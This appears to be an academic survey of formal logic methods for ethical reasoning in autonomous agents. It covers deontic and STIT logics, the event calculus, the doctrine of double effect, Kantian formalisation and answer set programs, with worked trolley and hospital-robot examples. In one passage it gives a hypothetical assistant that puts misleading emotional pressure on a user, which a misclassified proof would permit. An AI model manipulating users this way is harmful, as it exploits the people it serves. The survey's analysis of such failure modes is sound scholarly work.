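# Formal Ethical Reasoning in Logic-Based Agents: The Main Approaches and How They Compare with Cognitive Calculi

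## What it means to give an agent ethics in logic

Machine ethics is the study of how to make a machine's own decisions conform to ethical principles. It draws on computer science and moral philosophy, and it took shape as a research field around 2005. Researchers in one branch use formal logic. They write an ethical principle as formulas, describe a situation in the same language, and have a program work out which available actions the principle permits. The machines are autonomous agents, meaning robots or programs that choose actions without a person approving each one, such as care robots or driverless cars.

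### The task

Suppose a care robot has a dose of medicine to deliver at eight o'clock and finds the patient asleep. A logic-based reasoner needs a description of the situation, including that the patient is asleep, that the dose is due, and that a missed dose does a certain amount of harm. It also needs a principle, for instance that one may disturb a resting patient only to prevent harm, and a list of the actions open to the robot, such as waking the patient, waiting, or calling a nurse. It outputs a verdict on each action and a derivation, which is a chain of steps in which every line is either an input or follows from earlier lines by a fixed rule. *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect* (Govindarajulu and Bringsjord, 2017) defines a task of this kind for one principle, the doctrine of double effect. Its test takes the agent's background knowledge, a formula for the situation, the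 agent, the action, the time of acting, and a horizon beyond which effects no longer count, and returns whether the action complies with the doctrine.

The main appeal of giving an agent ethics in logic is that its verdicts come with derivations. Somebody who rejects a verdict can go through the steps and find the premise they disagree with, which is hard to do with a neural network trained on examples of moral judgments. For this reason, Zhong, Song and colleagues (2025), in their survey *Computational Machine Ethics*, credit logic-based methods with transparency and traceability. They also note that people have to encode all the relevant information by hand, and that the resulting systems work poorly outside the well-defined settings they were designed for.

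A derivation also does not protect anyone from a false description of the situation. If the care robot wrongly records that no dose is due, it will produce a valid proof that it should let the patient sleep. Dennis and Slavkovik (2018), in *Machines That Know Right And Cannot Do Wrong*, point out that the literature assumes, mostly without stating it, that the reasoner will have complex and nuanced information about the scene. The roboticist Ronald Arkin, who designed a module to veto unlawful uses of lethal force by targeting systems, was unusual in stating openly that his work assumed the machine could discriminate targets accurately "despite the fog of war".

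### Moor's four kinds of agent

"Ethical machine" can mean several things, and the philosopher James Moor, in *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots* (2009), separated four of them.

An *ethical impact agent* is any machine whose actions have good or bad consequences, whether or not anyone intended them. A digital watch is one if it helps its owner get to appointments on time. The robot camel jockeys of Qatar are another example, because they reduced the exploitation of children as riders. An *implicit ethical agent* has ethical considerations, usually safety or security, built into its design. A cash machine pays out the right sum because its engineers programmed it to, though nothing in the program represents honesty. An *explicit ethical agent* has general principles of conduct and applies them to many kinds of situations, including those where the principles conflict. A *full ethical agent* also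 makes ethical judgments, but it has consciousness, free will and intentionality (the capacity to have thoughts about things) as well. Normal adult humans are the standard example.

Logic-based machine ethics aims to build explicit ethical agents. Moor recommended the same target, arguing that full ethical agents might never exist and that stopping at implicit ones is "to be content with too little". Because people often disagree about the right answer, he thought the most credible test of a robot's competence would be to ask it for its justifications. This test suits logic fairly well, since a derivation is at least a candidate for a justification.

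Dennis and Slavkovik hold that an implicit ethical agent is clearly better where engineers can build one, because the engineers can then evaluate its moral choices in advance and give assurances about its behaviour. Explicit reasoning becomes the only option when the environment is too unpredictable or complex for that. This seems right, and it narrows the case for formal ethical reasoning, since a cash machine, for example, does not need to reason about honesty. Moor's categories are also imprecise, because, as Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues (2020) objected in *Implementations in Machine Ethics*, he never defines "agent". One can therefore dispute whether an aircraft's autopilot, which they list as an implicit ethical agent, is an agent at all.

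### Where the principles come from

Most of the principles come from three families of moral theory. Consequentialists judge an action by its results. Utilitarianism, the best-known version, holds that the right action is the one that produces the greatest net well-being for everyone affected. A program can approximate this by giving each outcome a number and adding up the numbers. Deontologists judge an action by whether it conforms to duties or rules, such as keeping promises or never treating a person merely as a means, and they do not think a good result automatically excuses a breach. Some follow W. D. Ross in treating duties as *prima facie*, meaning that each duty carries weight but another may outweigh it in a given case. Virtue ethicists begin with character and ask what a just or courageous person would do, and their approach is the hardest of the three to turn into formulas.

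Zhong and colleagues sort the field by the source of its ethics, how decisions are made and how the work is evaluated. Top-down methods start from a stated theory or rule, bottom-up methods learn from examples, and hybrid methods combine the two. Among the papers they examined that draw on rules or consequences, about 70% work top-down, and logic is a common way to do this. Virtue-based work is rare and splits evenly between top-down and bottom-up. Logicians should worry that nearly half of the top-down papers contain no evaluation, while most bottom-up papers do. Zhong and colleagues suggest that many top-down proposals never become complete programs that anyone could test, and offer a worked example instead.

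The field has grown quickly. In 2020, Tolmeijer and colleagues compiled what they considered an exhaustive set of implementations, with 49 papers describing 48 machines. Surveys before 2020 tended to leave out reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards and penalties. Such studies had multiplied since then, so Vishwanath, Dennis and Slavkovik (2024) reviewed them separately in *Reinforcement Learning and Machine ethics*. Formal work has also continued. *Formalizing Kantian Ethics* (2026) presents a logic for Kant's formula of universal law, which requires people to act only on maxims they could will everybody to follow. *Formal Raising* (2026) proposes applying formal ethical verification throughout an AI system's development.

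### Obligation, permission and prohibition

Deontic logic is the logic of what is obligatory, permissible and forbidden. Write O*p* for "it is obligatory that *p*" and ¬ for "not". The other two notions then need no separate treatment:

- *p* is permissible when its opposite is not obligatory: P*p* = ¬O¬*p*.
- *p* is forbidden when its opposite is obligatory: F*p* = O¬*p*.

If you must return a friend's car by noon, you are forbidden not to. A logic can start from prohibition and define obligation as O*p* = F¬*p*, or start from permission and define it as O*p* = ¬P¬*p*. In this sense, permissible acts include both obligatory acts and optional ones, which are neither obligatory nor forbidden.

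The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* (2006) explains that philosophers modelled these definitions on the older logic of necessity and possibility, with obligation in the place of necessity. The analogy fails in one important way, because whatever is necessarily true is true. People often violate obligations, so O*p* does not imply *p*. An agent therefore has to represent what ought to happen separately from what does happen.

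The scheme also classifies everything as exactly one of obligatory, optional or forbidden. This depends on the assumption that obligations never conflict, in symbols ¬(O*p* ∧ O¬*p*), where ∧ means "and". Incompatible promises are a reason to doubt that assumption, since someone who makes two of them seems obliged to keep both.

### Belief and exceptions

A logic is *extensional* if swapping two names for the same thing never changes whether a sentence is true. Suppose the man at the door is the plumber. If the man at the door is tall, then the plumber is tall, and an extensional logic correctly allows this inference. But if Ruth has not recognised him and believes that the man at the door is a burglar, it does not follow that she believes the plumber is a burglar. An *intensional* logic blocks the swap inside "Ruth believes that...".

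Ethical reasoning soon involves such contexts, because whether someone did wrong often depends on what they believed or intended. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord argue that extensional systems "can quickly generate inconsistencies" when they have to represent knowledge, belief and intention, and they use a cognitive calculus, a formal language with dedicated operators for these states. But they acknowledge that two earlier research groups had implemented the doctrine of double effect, a principle about intended harm, in extensional logic programs. The disagreement is therefore about how much of a moral principle a program can capture without operators for mental states.

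The other distinction concerns what happens when an agent learns something new. Ordinary mathematical logic is *monotonic*, meaning that extra premises can add conclusions but never remove them. In *non-monotonic* reasoning, a new fact can withdraw an earlier conclusion. For example, if a bakery opens on Mondays and today is Monday, I expect it to be open. If I then hear that today is a public holiday, I drop that conclusion without rejecting either premise. An agent needs this kind of reasoning to follow moral rules with exceptions, such as a rule to keep promises unless someone is injured and needs help.

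### The event calculus

To judge an action, an agent needs to know what the action would bring about. Many of the systems in this field get that from the event calculus, which Robert Kowalski and Marek Sergot introduced in 1986. It is a set of axioms that determine which facts hold at which times, given the events that start and end them. A fact of this kind, true at one time and false at another, is a *fluent*. The smallest useful example comes from Shanahan, in *The Event Calculus Explained*, who gives it in words. In symbols it takes three lines:

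```
Initiates(Eat, Happy, t)
Happens(Eat, 12:00)
HoldsAt(Happy, 12:05)
```

The first line is the general rule that eating at any time *t* initiates the fluent Happy. The second records what happened. The third follows from these two by the axiom that a fluent holds at a given time if some earlier event initiated it and no event in between terminated it.

The last condition is hard to establish because nothing in the first two lines rules out bad news at 12:03. Strictly, then, the conclusion does not follow. Shanahan illustrates the problem with a well-known puzzle in which someone loads a gun, sneezes, and then shoots. Unless the programmer adds that sneezing does not unload guns, the logic allows for the victim to survive. Nobody can list every non-effect of every action, and this difficulty is called the frame problem. Shanahan's remedy is to assume by default that the only events are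 the listed ones and that they have only their listed effects. This makes the reasoning as a whole non-monotonic, meaning that new premises can invalidate earlier conclusions. If we add a line for bad news at 12:03 and another for its effect on Happy, the conclusion about 12:05 no longer follows.

A program can use the same axioms to predict the outcome of given events and to plan, which means searching for events that would lead to a desired outcome. An ethical reasoner can use prediction to find out who gets hurt and planning to look for a way in which nobody gets hurt.

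### Double effect and the two trolley cases

Some actions do good and harm at once, and the doctrine of double effect is a principle for deciding when such an action is permissible. The idea goes back to Thomas Aquinas on killing in self-defence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* gives a standard version by Joseph Mangan from 1949, with four conditions that must all hold:

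1. The act in itself is good, or at least morally neutral.
2. The agent intends the good effect and does not intend the bad one.
3. The bad effect is not the means to the good effect.
4. The reason for allowing the bad effect is serious enough to justify it.

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord state the fourth condition numerically, requiring the net benefit to exceed a fixed positive threshold. They also add to the informal doctrine the condition that the agent would rather not be in the situation at all. Their formal version omits this condition because it requires difficult counterfactual reasoning.

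Two cases have become the usual tests of the doctrine of double effect. In both, a runaway trolley is heading for five people who cannot get off the track. In the *switch* case, a bystander can divert it onto a side track, where it will kill one person. The doctrine permits this if saving a net four lives meets its threshold for a serious enough reason. Turning a switch is neutral in itself, and the bystander intends to save the five, foreseeing but not intending the one death. That death is also not a means of saving the five, who would be just as safe if the side track were empty.

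In the *push* case there is no side track, and the only way to stop the trolley is to push another bystander in front of it. Pushing would still save five people and kill one, but the doctrine forbids it. The third condition fails because the harm to the bystander is the means of stopping the trolley, and the second fails because anyone who intends to save the five this way also intends that harm.

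A program that only counts lives permits the act in both cases, while a program with a flat rule against any act that kills forbids it in both. The doctrine of double effect distinguishes the two cases, as many people do. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord cite a 2007 study by Marc Hauser and colleagues in which a large number of participants, whatever their background or ethical outlook, answered such dilemmas in line with the doctrine.

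The conditions were easy to apply here because the description already specified what each agent intended. Philosophers have found intentions hard to determine. One could argue that the person who pushes needs only a heavy body on the track and would be delighted if its owner survived, which makes the death look like a side effect. This is the problem of closeness, which concerns how closely a harm must be tied to the means for someone who intends the means to count as intending the harm. It has no agreed solution. Joshua Knobe also found in experiments that people are more willing to call a result intentional when they disapprove of it. If a driver diverts a trolley away from a rare wildflower and kills a workman, many will be tempted to say the driver intended the death, even though the mechanics are the same as in the switch case. A programmer who specifies the agent's intentions by hand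 may likewise be writing in part of the verdict.

Nallur (2020) observed in *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* that many researchers validate their systems on dilemmas of this sort, counting an implementation as successful if it resolves the dilemma in a particular way. For these two cases, the expected answer is to permit the switch and forbid the push. A program that returns this answer has probably encoded the doctrine correctly, but it is less certain that the answer is right. John Mikhail treats the paired intuitions as evidence that something like double effect guides ordinary moral judgment, but Alison McIntyre denies that the doctrine can explain why diverting the trolley is permissible. Judith Jarvis Thomson, whose papers made the pair famous, argued in 2008 that the bystander should not turn the switch either.

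## Proving that an action is permitted in deontic logic

In 2005 Konstantine Arkoudas, Selmer Bringsjord and Paul Bello proposed that a robot in a place like a hospital should act only when it has a machine-checked proof that the action is permissible under an ethical code that people have chosen. Bringsjord, Arkoudas and Bello (2006), in *Toward a General Logicist Methodology for Engineering Ethically Correct Robots*, turned the proposal into a general method. People first pick the code, which may mix theories, for example a utilitarian rule for doses of painkiller and a deontological one for mercy killing. Engineers translate the code into a deontic logic and add general truths, such as how moments in time are ordered, and facts about the workplace, such as the hospital's floor plan. A program called a theorem prover then searches for derivations from all of these formulas. If it cannot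 settle a case, the robot stops and human overseers take over.

Bringsjord and his co-authors argue that proofs give better grounds for trusting a robot than tests do. A robot that has behaved well in every test may still misbehave in the next case, whereas a proof covers every case that fits its premises. They also wanted proofs that people could follow, so they preferred natural deduction to resolution, a technique that many theorem provers use but whose output only specialists can read. In natural deduction, one supposes something, works out what follows and then discharges the supposition, much as mathematicians do on paper.

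### Seeing to it that

In standard deontic logic, nothing in the formula O*p* indicates who has to bring *p* about. If *p* is "the patient has her medicine", neither the robot nor the nurse has a duty yet. For this reason the three researchers turned to a logic by the philosopher John Horty, which has two operators for agents:

- Δ(*a*, *p*): agent *a* sees to it that *p*.
- ⊙(*a*, *p*): agent *a* ought to see to it that *p*.

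Horty built on an existing logic of action, usually called STIT, short for "seeing to it that". In STIT, a choice is a set of possible outcomes. The agent picks the set, and the choices of other agents help determine which outcome in it comes about. An agent sees to it that *p* if *p* is true in every outcome in the set it picks.

In *Proof Theory and Decision Procedures for Deontic STIT Logics*, Lyon and van Berkel (2024) illustrate this with two cyclists, Jade and Kai, riding towards each other. Each can keep left or keep right, which makes four possible outcomes. By keeping left, Jade sees to it that she is on the left, but not that they avoid a collision, because that also depends on Kai. British traffic law obliges both of them to keep left. If Jade keeps right anyway, the logic can express that she had a duty, could have fulfilled it, and saw to its violation.

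Jade's duty comes from a traffic law, but Horty (2001) derives duties from the value of outcomes. In *Agency and deontic logic*, he argues that what an agent ought to do is different from what it ought to be that the agent does. Suppose a care robot can give an untested drug, which will either cure the patient or kill her, or a standard drug, which will keep her stable. In the best possible outcome the robot has given the untested drug, so in a sense it ought to be that the robot gives it, but few people would conclude that the robot ought to give it.

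Horty avoids that conclusion by comparing whole choices, using a dominance ordering that he adapted in *Agency and obligation* (1996) from the theory of decisions under uncertainty. One choice dominates another if it does at least as well whatever the other agents do, and better in at least one case. A choice is optimal if no other choice dominates it. When the agent has finitely many choices, ⊙(*a*, *p*) holds if every optimal choice guarantees *p*.

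For example, suppose waking a patient is worth 5 if a nurse is nearby and 1 if not, while waiting is worth 4 and 0 respectively. Waking dominates waiting because it is worth more in both cases, so the robot ought to wake the patient. Baniasadi, Parent and colleagues use a stricter comparison in *A Model for Regulating of Ethical Preferences in Machine Ethics*, requiring every outcome of the better choice to be at least as good as every outcome of the worse one. Waking fails this test because waking without a nurse nearby is worth 1 and waiting with one nearby is worth 4, so the robot is no longer obliged to wake the patient.

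Dominance is limited because the ordering does not take probabilities into account. In the untested drug example, neither drug dominates the other, so both choices are optimal and the robot may give either, even if the untested drug kills 99 patients in 100.

A theorem prover works with axioms and rules, so Horty's definition in terms of outcomes was not enough for automation. Yuko Murakami supplied a sound and complete set of axioms in 2004, meaning that one can derive from them all the formulas valid under Horty's definition and no others. She also showed that the logic is decidable, so that a program can in principle settle the validity of any formula in it. Two principles that hold in the logic are:

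```
⊙(a, p) → ◇Δ(a, p)       if a ought to do it, a can do it
⊙(a, p) → ¬⊙(a, ¬p)      a never has contradictory duties
```

Here ◇ means "it is possible that". The logic also assumes that agents are independent, which means no agent's choice can block a choice open to another at the same moment.

### The hospital example

Arkoudas and his colleagues encoded a natural deduction system for Horty's logic in Athena, a program in which people write proofs, call on automated provers and have every step checked. Bringsjord and colleagues describe a simplified version that works with any standard prover for first-order logic, the ordinary logic of "all" and "some". It treats each deontic formula as an object that first-order logic can refer to. The operators become functions that build such objects, and a predicate T marks the ones that are theorems:

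```
O-star ==> T(o(r1, n(term)))
```

This means that if the ethical code O* is in force, it is a theorem that robot R1 ought to see to it that *term* does not happen. The prover does not need a built-in notion of obligation.

Their worked example takes place in an intensive care unit. Robot R1 looks after a patient on life support, and robot R2 looks after a patient who needs a very expensive painkiller. R1 could end its patient's life support to obtain organs for five other people (*term*). R2 could hold back the painkiller to save money (*delay*). Four ethical codes are candidates:

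| Code | Duty of R1 | Duty of R2 | Does the best outcome follow? |
|---|---|---|---|
| J | End life support | None stated | No |
| J* | End life support | Delay the painkiller | No |
| O | None stated | Do not delay | No |
| O* | Do not end life support | Do not delay | Yes |

Bringsjord and his co-authors then grade the four combinations of actions. The best is the one in which R1 continues life support and R2 gives the painkiller, and the worst is the one in which both robots do the opposite. Finally they suppose each code in turn and ask the prover whether the best outcome follows. For O* the derivation goes like this:

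```
1. O* is in force                       supposition
2. ⊙(R1, ¬term)                         from 1
3. ⊙(R2, ¬delay)                        from 1, since O* includes O
4. Δ(R1, ¬term) and Δ(R2, ¬delay)       from 2 and 3, if the robots

meet their obligations
5. The best outcome occurs              from 4 and the grading
```

Code O fails because R1 has no stated duty under it and might still end life support.

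For line 4, Bringsjord and his co-authors also assume that if a robot ought to see to it that it ought to see to it that *p*, then it sees to it that *p*. They regard these doubled obligations as more demanding than ordinary ones. But in the semantics that Lyon and van Berkel give for Horty's logic, an agent that has a duty in one outcome of a moment has it in all of them, so doubled and ordinary obligations are equivalent. The premise therefore means that the robots always do what they ought to do. Bringsjord and his co-authors liken it to a theorem of ordinary modal logic, but it cannot be a theorem of Horty's logic, because Jade can violate her duty by keeping right.

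The example shows that a humane code leads to the best outcome if the robots obey it, but not that they will obey it, which was one of the questions the proposal was meant to answer. Horty's comparison of choices also has no role in the example, since the code supplies the duties and people grade the outcomes by hand.

Lyon and van Berkel point out that the Athena work included no search procedure that was sure to stop, did not construct explicit proofs automatically, and did not explain failed searches. The lack of explanation matters a great deal for a robot that may act only on proofs, because a failed search could mean that the action is forbidden or merely that the prover needed more time. Their own algorithm always stops and returns either a proof or a counter-model, a concrete situation where the premises are true and the conclusion is false. A robot could use it to work out its duties,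 check whether a planned choice complies with them, and find out whether it can still fulfil all of them together.

Speed remains a problem. Earlier work showed that deciding formulas about several agents is NEXPTIME-complete even without obligations, so the worst-case running time grows at least exponentially with the length of the formula. Lyon and van Berkel accept that such methods may not suit decisions a robot has to make quickly.

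### Values, and the lack of "every"

Horty's models rank outcomes by a single scale of social value. Emiliano Lorini's logic of moral agency, DL-MA (2012), also has formulas about an agent's own values, which can be used to relate its choices to those values. A later logic by Lorini and Giovanni Sartor has an operator for "agent *a* rationally sees to it that *p*". Baniasadi and colleagues use this operator to represent choices that comply with rules, and combine it with Horty's "ought". The formula means that if *a*'s actual choice is rational, that choice guarantees *p*. The formula is therefore true for any *p* when *a* chooses irrationally, so it cannot by itself show that the agent behaved well.

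DL-MA is a propositional logic, as is the version of Horty's logic that Lyon and van Berkel automate. Propositional logics cannot express "every" or "some". Bringsjord and colleagues illustrate this limitation with Isaac Asimov's rule that a robot may not harm a human being. They formalise its central part as a statement about every robot *x*, every human *y* and every state of affairs *p*: if *p* would injure *y*, then *x* ought to see to it that *p* does not happen. A propositional logic needs a separate formula for each combination. Two robots, fifty patients and a hundred possible injuries would require 10,000 formulas, and each new patient would add another 200. The hospital example avoids this problem because it has only two robots, two patients and two actions.

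### Comparing logics in one prover

Horty's is one of many deontic logics, and a developer may not know in advance which one a task needs. A puzzle by Roderick Chisholm from 1963 shows how the wrong choice can fail. Bringsjord and his co-authors give it a medical setting:

1. Jones ought to perform life-saving surgery.
2. It ought to be that if Jones performs the surgery, he tells the patient that he will.
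3. If Jones does not perform the surgery, he ought not to tell the patient that he will.
4. Jones does not perform the surgery.

All four sentences could easily be true together. But in standard deontic logic, sentences 1 and 2 imply that Jones ought to tell the patient, while 3 and 4 imply that he ought not to. An axiom of the logic rules out such conflicting duties, so the four sentences are inconsistent.

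Dyadic deontic logics avoid this by attaching a condition to each obligation. In Lennart Åqvist's system E, "*q* is obligatory, given *p*" is true if *q* holds in all the best situations in which *p* holds. The duty to tell the patient then concerns the best situations in which Jones operates, and the duty to keep quiet concerns the best ones in which he does not.

Writing a new theorem prover for every such logic would take years of specialist work. Benzmüller, Parent and van der Torre (2019), in *Designing Normative Theories for Ethical and Legal Reasoning*, present a way around this, a framework with the name LogiKEy. They define each deontic logic inside higher-order logic, which is more expressive than first-order logic because it can also quantify over properties and functions. Good provers for it already exist. The trick is to treat a deontic formula as a function that takes a possible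 world and returns true or false. Obligation then needs one line:

```
O p  =  λw. ∀v. (R w v → p v)
```

O*p* is the function that returns true at a world *w* if *p* is true at every world that is ideal from the standpoint of *w*. The relation R picks out these ideal worlds. If a developer adds that every world has at least one ideal world, the prover can derive the axiom that rules out contradictory duties. The developer can try another logic with the same prover by changing the definitions.

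LogiKEy has three layers, with the logic at the bottom, an ethical or legal theory above it, and applications at the top. If a problem arises in an application, the developer can revise the theory or even the logic. The main tool is Isabelle/HOL, a proof assistant that passes problems to several automated provers and searches for counter-models. By 2019, researchers had embedded standard deontic logic and two dyadic logics, including system E, and had proved these embeddings faithful, meaning that each yields exactly the theorems of the original logic. They had only begun to experiment with input/output logic, which defines obligations by applying explicit rules to facts and so has no possible worlds to translate.

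Benzmüller and colleagues report two case studies, one on duties that arise after a breach of European data protection law and one formalising the philosopher Alan Gewirth's argument for a supreme moral principle. Higher-order logic is undecidable, so a search may run forever, but they found that this was often not a problem. Many simple deontic formulas translate into a decidable part of the logic. The approach suits a designer better than a robot caring for a patient, because the designer can stop a search and try something else.

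### Kant's universal law

Somebody has to tell the hospital robots which actions are forbidden. Some researchers have looked for a principle general enough to produce such rules. In *Toward Non-Intuition-Based Machine Ethics*, Hooker and Kim (2018) treat every action as having reasons, derive ethical principles from the conditions that make those reasons coherent, and write the principles in quantified modal logic. Kant's formula of universal law is the best-known candidate for such a general principle. In *Formalizing Kantian Ethics*, Taylor Olson builds a logic for it, called the Formula of the Universal Law Logic.

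Its obligations and permissions apply to maxims, which pair an action with a purpose. Olson's main example is Karli, who considers making a false promise to repay her friend Jan in order to get money for travel. A program would test her maxim in three steps:

1. Turn the maxim into a universal law: everyone who wants travel money makes a false promise to somebody.
2. Suppose that Karli wills both this law and her own maxim.
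3. Check whether a contradiction follows.

If everybody made false promises to get money, nobody would believe them, and a false promise would no longer bring in money. But Karli, in acting on her maxim, assumes that her promise will get her money. She therefore wills both that the promise works and that it does not, and this contradiction makes her maxim impermissible. Because the purpose is part of the maxim, the logic can also treat a killer with a knife differently from a surgeon who cuts into a willing patient.

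Olson tests the logic by proving by hand that three maxims are impermissible: making the false promise, murdering a rival for a job, and never helping anyone in order to have more leisure. Lavanya Singh (2022) had earlier formalised the same formula using a dyadic deontic logic in Isabelle, so a computer checked the proofs.

Olson's proofs use no premises about right and wrong, but they need factual premises about the world. One of these, that people believe promises to repay only if nobody makes false ones, is too strong. Karli's own lie then makes her lie ineffective by itself, so the contradiction appears without any universal law. If we add the premise that one stranger makes a false promise, the same rules forbid Karli to get the money by an honest promise. Olson accepts that promising survives occasional breaches, and plans to add quantifiers such as "few" and "most" to express this.

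Proving permissibility is also difficult in this logic, where a maxim is permissible if no contradiction follows from willing it as a law. A program can show that a maxim is impermissible by finding a contradiction, but to show that a maxim is permissible, it must prove that no contradiction follows. In a logic with quantifiers, no program can do this in every case.

### Duties over time

Many requirements concern a system's behaviour over time. A bank might have to ensure that every applicant it refuses eventually receives an explanation. Deontic temporal logics express such requirements by combining obligation with operators such as "always" and "eventually". *Formal Raising* describes one such logic by Priya and Rao, who used it to state fairness and explainability requirements. They applied automated theorem proving to COMPAS, a program that estimates whether a defendant will reoffend,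 and to systems that predict whether borrowers will repay loans.

Other researchers use model checking, in which a program checks whether a mathematical model of the system satisfies a formula. Ghosh and Smith classified the actions in such a model as obligatory, permissible or forbidden, and tried the method on an autonomous drone. Colin Shea-Blymyer and Houssam Abbas wrote a model checker for a variant of Horty's logic combined with a logic of branching time. It determines whether a given obligation holds in a given model, which is a narrower task than deciding whether a formula is valid in all models.

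### What the proof guarantees

A proof that an action is permitted is only as reliable as its description of the situation, as with the care robot that wrongly records that no dose is due. In *Formal Raising*, Drechsler and Plump give the example of an assistant that puts misleading emotional pressure on a user. If the software has classified the conversation as free of manipulation, a flawless proof will show that the pressure is permitted. Olson's logic has the same weakness, since "Karli destroys a collection of cells" may be a true description of a murder, and the maxim might pass under that description.

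The logic itself can be wrong too. Ernst Mally published the first deontic logic in 1926, and its axioms, combined with ordinary implication, prove that whatever is the case is obligatory, so a robot using it could justify anything it did. Modern systems have milder problems. *Multiagent Deontic Logic and its Challenges* discusses Ross's paradox, in which "you ought to mail the letter" implies "you ought to mail or burn the letter". Horty's logic allows the same inference, so a robot that ought to give a patient medicine also ought to give the medicine or throw it away. This is harmless while the original duty remains in force, but a planner that used only the derived duty could fulfil it by throwing the medicine away.

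Missing premises are less dangerous in one respect, because a robot that cannot prove an action permissible will not perform it. But in intensive care, a patient could die while the robot waits for a human overseer.

Contradictory premises are worse, because anything follows from a contradiction in classical logic. Chisholm's puzzle shows that a plausible set of duties can produce a contradiction as soon as somebody fails to do their job. If Jones skips the surgery, a robot that reasons from those four sentences in standard deontic logic can prove that switching off life support is permissible. Bringsjord and colleagues acknowledge that people working alongside robots will sometimes fail in this way, and that their method did not yet provide for it.

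## Logic programs with exceptions, causes and counterfactuals

Following moral rules with exceptions requires non-monotonic reasoning, and answer set programming (ASP) is a form of logic programming that supports it. A programmer can write "never lie" as a default, which applies unless the program can derive an exception. A program called a solver computes every consistent set of conclusions the rules support, and each such set is called an answer set.

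### Lying to a murderer

Immanuel Kant held that one must tell the truth even to a murderer who asks where a friend is hiding. Benjamin Constant objected that morality has many principles, some more general than others, and that nobody owes the truth to someone who does not deserve it. *Ethical System Formalization using Non-Monotonic Logics* (Ganascia, 2007) formalizes both positions as ASP programs, along with a third that Ganascia traces to Aristotle.

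A miniature version of Constant's position is enough to show how a solver handles a rule and its exception:

```
1. asked.
2. truth :- asked, not -deserves.
3. lie :- asked, -deserves.
4. -deserves :- murderous.
```

The sign `:-` means "if" and the comma means "and". Line 1 is the fact that somebody has asked the agent a question. The program contains two kinds of negation. The minus sign is ordinary negation, so `-deserves` means that the questioner does not deserve the truth. The word `not` is negation as failure, and `not X` holds when the program cannot derive X. Under line 2, the agent tells the truth unless it can prove that the questioner does not deserve it. If the condition were `deserves`, the agent would first have to prove that the questioner deserves the truth.

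To check a candidate set by hand, first cross out every rule that contains `not X` for some X in the set. Then delete the remaining `not` conditions, since the candidate satisfies them, and work out everything that follows from the rules that are left. The candidate is an answer set if this gives back exactly the same set. The table does this for the four lines above, and again after adding a fifth line, `murderous.`

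| Lines | Candidate | Line 2 becomes | What follows | Answer set? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | asked, truth | `truth :- asked` | asked, truth | Yes |
| 1–4 | asked, -deserves, lie | crossed out | asked | No |
| 1–5 | asked, murderous, truth | `truth :- asked` | asked, murderous, truth, -deserves, lie | No |
| 1–5 | asked, murderous, -deserves, lie | crossed out | asked, murderous, -deserves, lie | Yes |

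With the extra fact the agent lies, although nobody has touched line 2.

Some programs have several answer sets. When `asked` is true, the rules `truth :- asked, not lie` and `lie :- asked, not truth` produce two, one for each reply. Programmers use such pairs of rules to represent an agent's options. They then remove unwanted answer sets with constraints, which are rules with nothing before the `:-`. For example, `:- lie` removes every answer set in which the agent lies.

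In all three of Ganascia's programs, an agent may perform an action if it achieves the agent's goal and passes a moral test, which differs by theory. In the Aristotelian program, an action fails if its worst consequence is worse than the worst consequence of an alternative. Somebody has to supply the ranking of consequences. If the ranking treats both lying and murder as bad but does not order them, the answer sets are split evenly between telling the truth and lying. Adding a line that ranks lying as less bad than murder removes all the answer sets in which the agent tells the truth, but Ganascia points out that the framework has no principle for deriving that line.

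The Kantian program drops the ranking. It lets the agent adopt either truth-telling or lying as a maxim, extends that maxim to everybody, and counts anyone with a maxim of lying as untrustworthy. A constraint requires that at least one person remain trustworthy. If the agent adopts lying, everybody lies and the constraint removes that answer set, so the agent must tell the truth and give up the friend. The program still allows a liar called Peter, whom the agent stops trusting.

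| Theory | Replies in the answer sets when a murderer asks |
|---|---|
| Aristotle, with lying and murder unranked | Half truth, half lie |
| Aristotle, with lying ranked as better than murder | Lie |
| Kant | Truth |
| Constant | Lie |

As Ganascia stresses, Constant's program yields the lie without any line that ranks lying above denouncing a friend. But the program contains that preference in another form. Questioners do not deserve the truth if its worst consequence is worse than a lie, and murder counts by default as worse than anything. The same defaults also make lying worse than murder, but no rule in Constant's program uses that comparison.

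Kant's verdict also depends on a modelling choice. Ganascia reads Kant as treating speech as a public act, so the action "tell a lie" has no parameter for the listener. The program therefore cannot express a narrower maxim, such as lying only to murderers. If everybody adopted that maxim, people could still trust each other in ordinary conversation.

### From events to a verdict

In the lying programs, the programmer writes in by hand that telling the truth leads to a murder. Ganascia later worked with Fiona Berreby and Gauvain Bourgne on programs that derive such causal claims. Their 2015 paper, *Modelling Moral Reasoning and Ethical Responsibility with Logic Programming*, criticised an earlier model of the trolley cases by Luís Moniz Pereira and Ari Saptawijaya. That model's rules labelled the death in the push case an intentional killing and the death in the switch case an unintentional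 one, and a constraint forbade intentional killing, so the programmer had in effect supplied the verdict. Berreby, Bourgne and Ganascia wanted to describe the world without any ethics and then apply separate ethical rules to that description.

They describe the world in a modified event calculus that includes automatic events as well as the actions an agent chooses. Automatic events happen as soon as their preconditions hold. For example, a train on one section of track runs on to the next. Some fluents, such as the train being on a particular section, last for only one time step. Events can also have priorities. A crash takes priority over running on, so a train that hits somebody stops.

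The program works out causes from this description. If an event brings about a fluent, and the fluent is a precondition of a second event that then occurs, the second event is a consequence of the first. These links form chains. An event *prevents* a second event if it removes one of the second event's preconditions (directly or further up the chain), all the remaining preconditions hold, and the second event never happens.

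Berreby, Bourgne and Ganascia (2017), in *A Declarative Modular Framework for Representing and Applying Ethical Principles*, organised the whole procedure into four linked models:

1. The action model takes the agent's action and returns a trace of which events occur and which fluents hold at each time.
2. The causal model works out which of these events led to which.
3. The model of the Good marks events as good or bad and gives them weights.
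4. The model of the Right applies a principle and returns "permissible" or "impermissible".

The trolley cases show what passes from one stage to the next. In the 2015 version, five people are on section 4 of the main track, one person is on section 3 of a side track, and one man is on a bridge. The train starts on section 0 of the main track. The action model gives these traces:

| Time | Switch | Push |
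|---|---|---|
| 0 | The agent diverts the train to the side track | The agent pushes the man onto main section 2, and the train runs to main section 1 |
| 1 | The train runs to side section 1 | The train runs to main section 2 |
| 2 | The train runs to side section 2 | The train hits the man and stops |
| 3 | The train runs to side section 3 | |
| 4 | The train hits the one person | |

In the published trace for the switch, the train starts rolling in the same step in which the agent diverts it, so at time 1 it is on both tracks at once. A priority between events then discards the copy on the main track without affecting the verdict.

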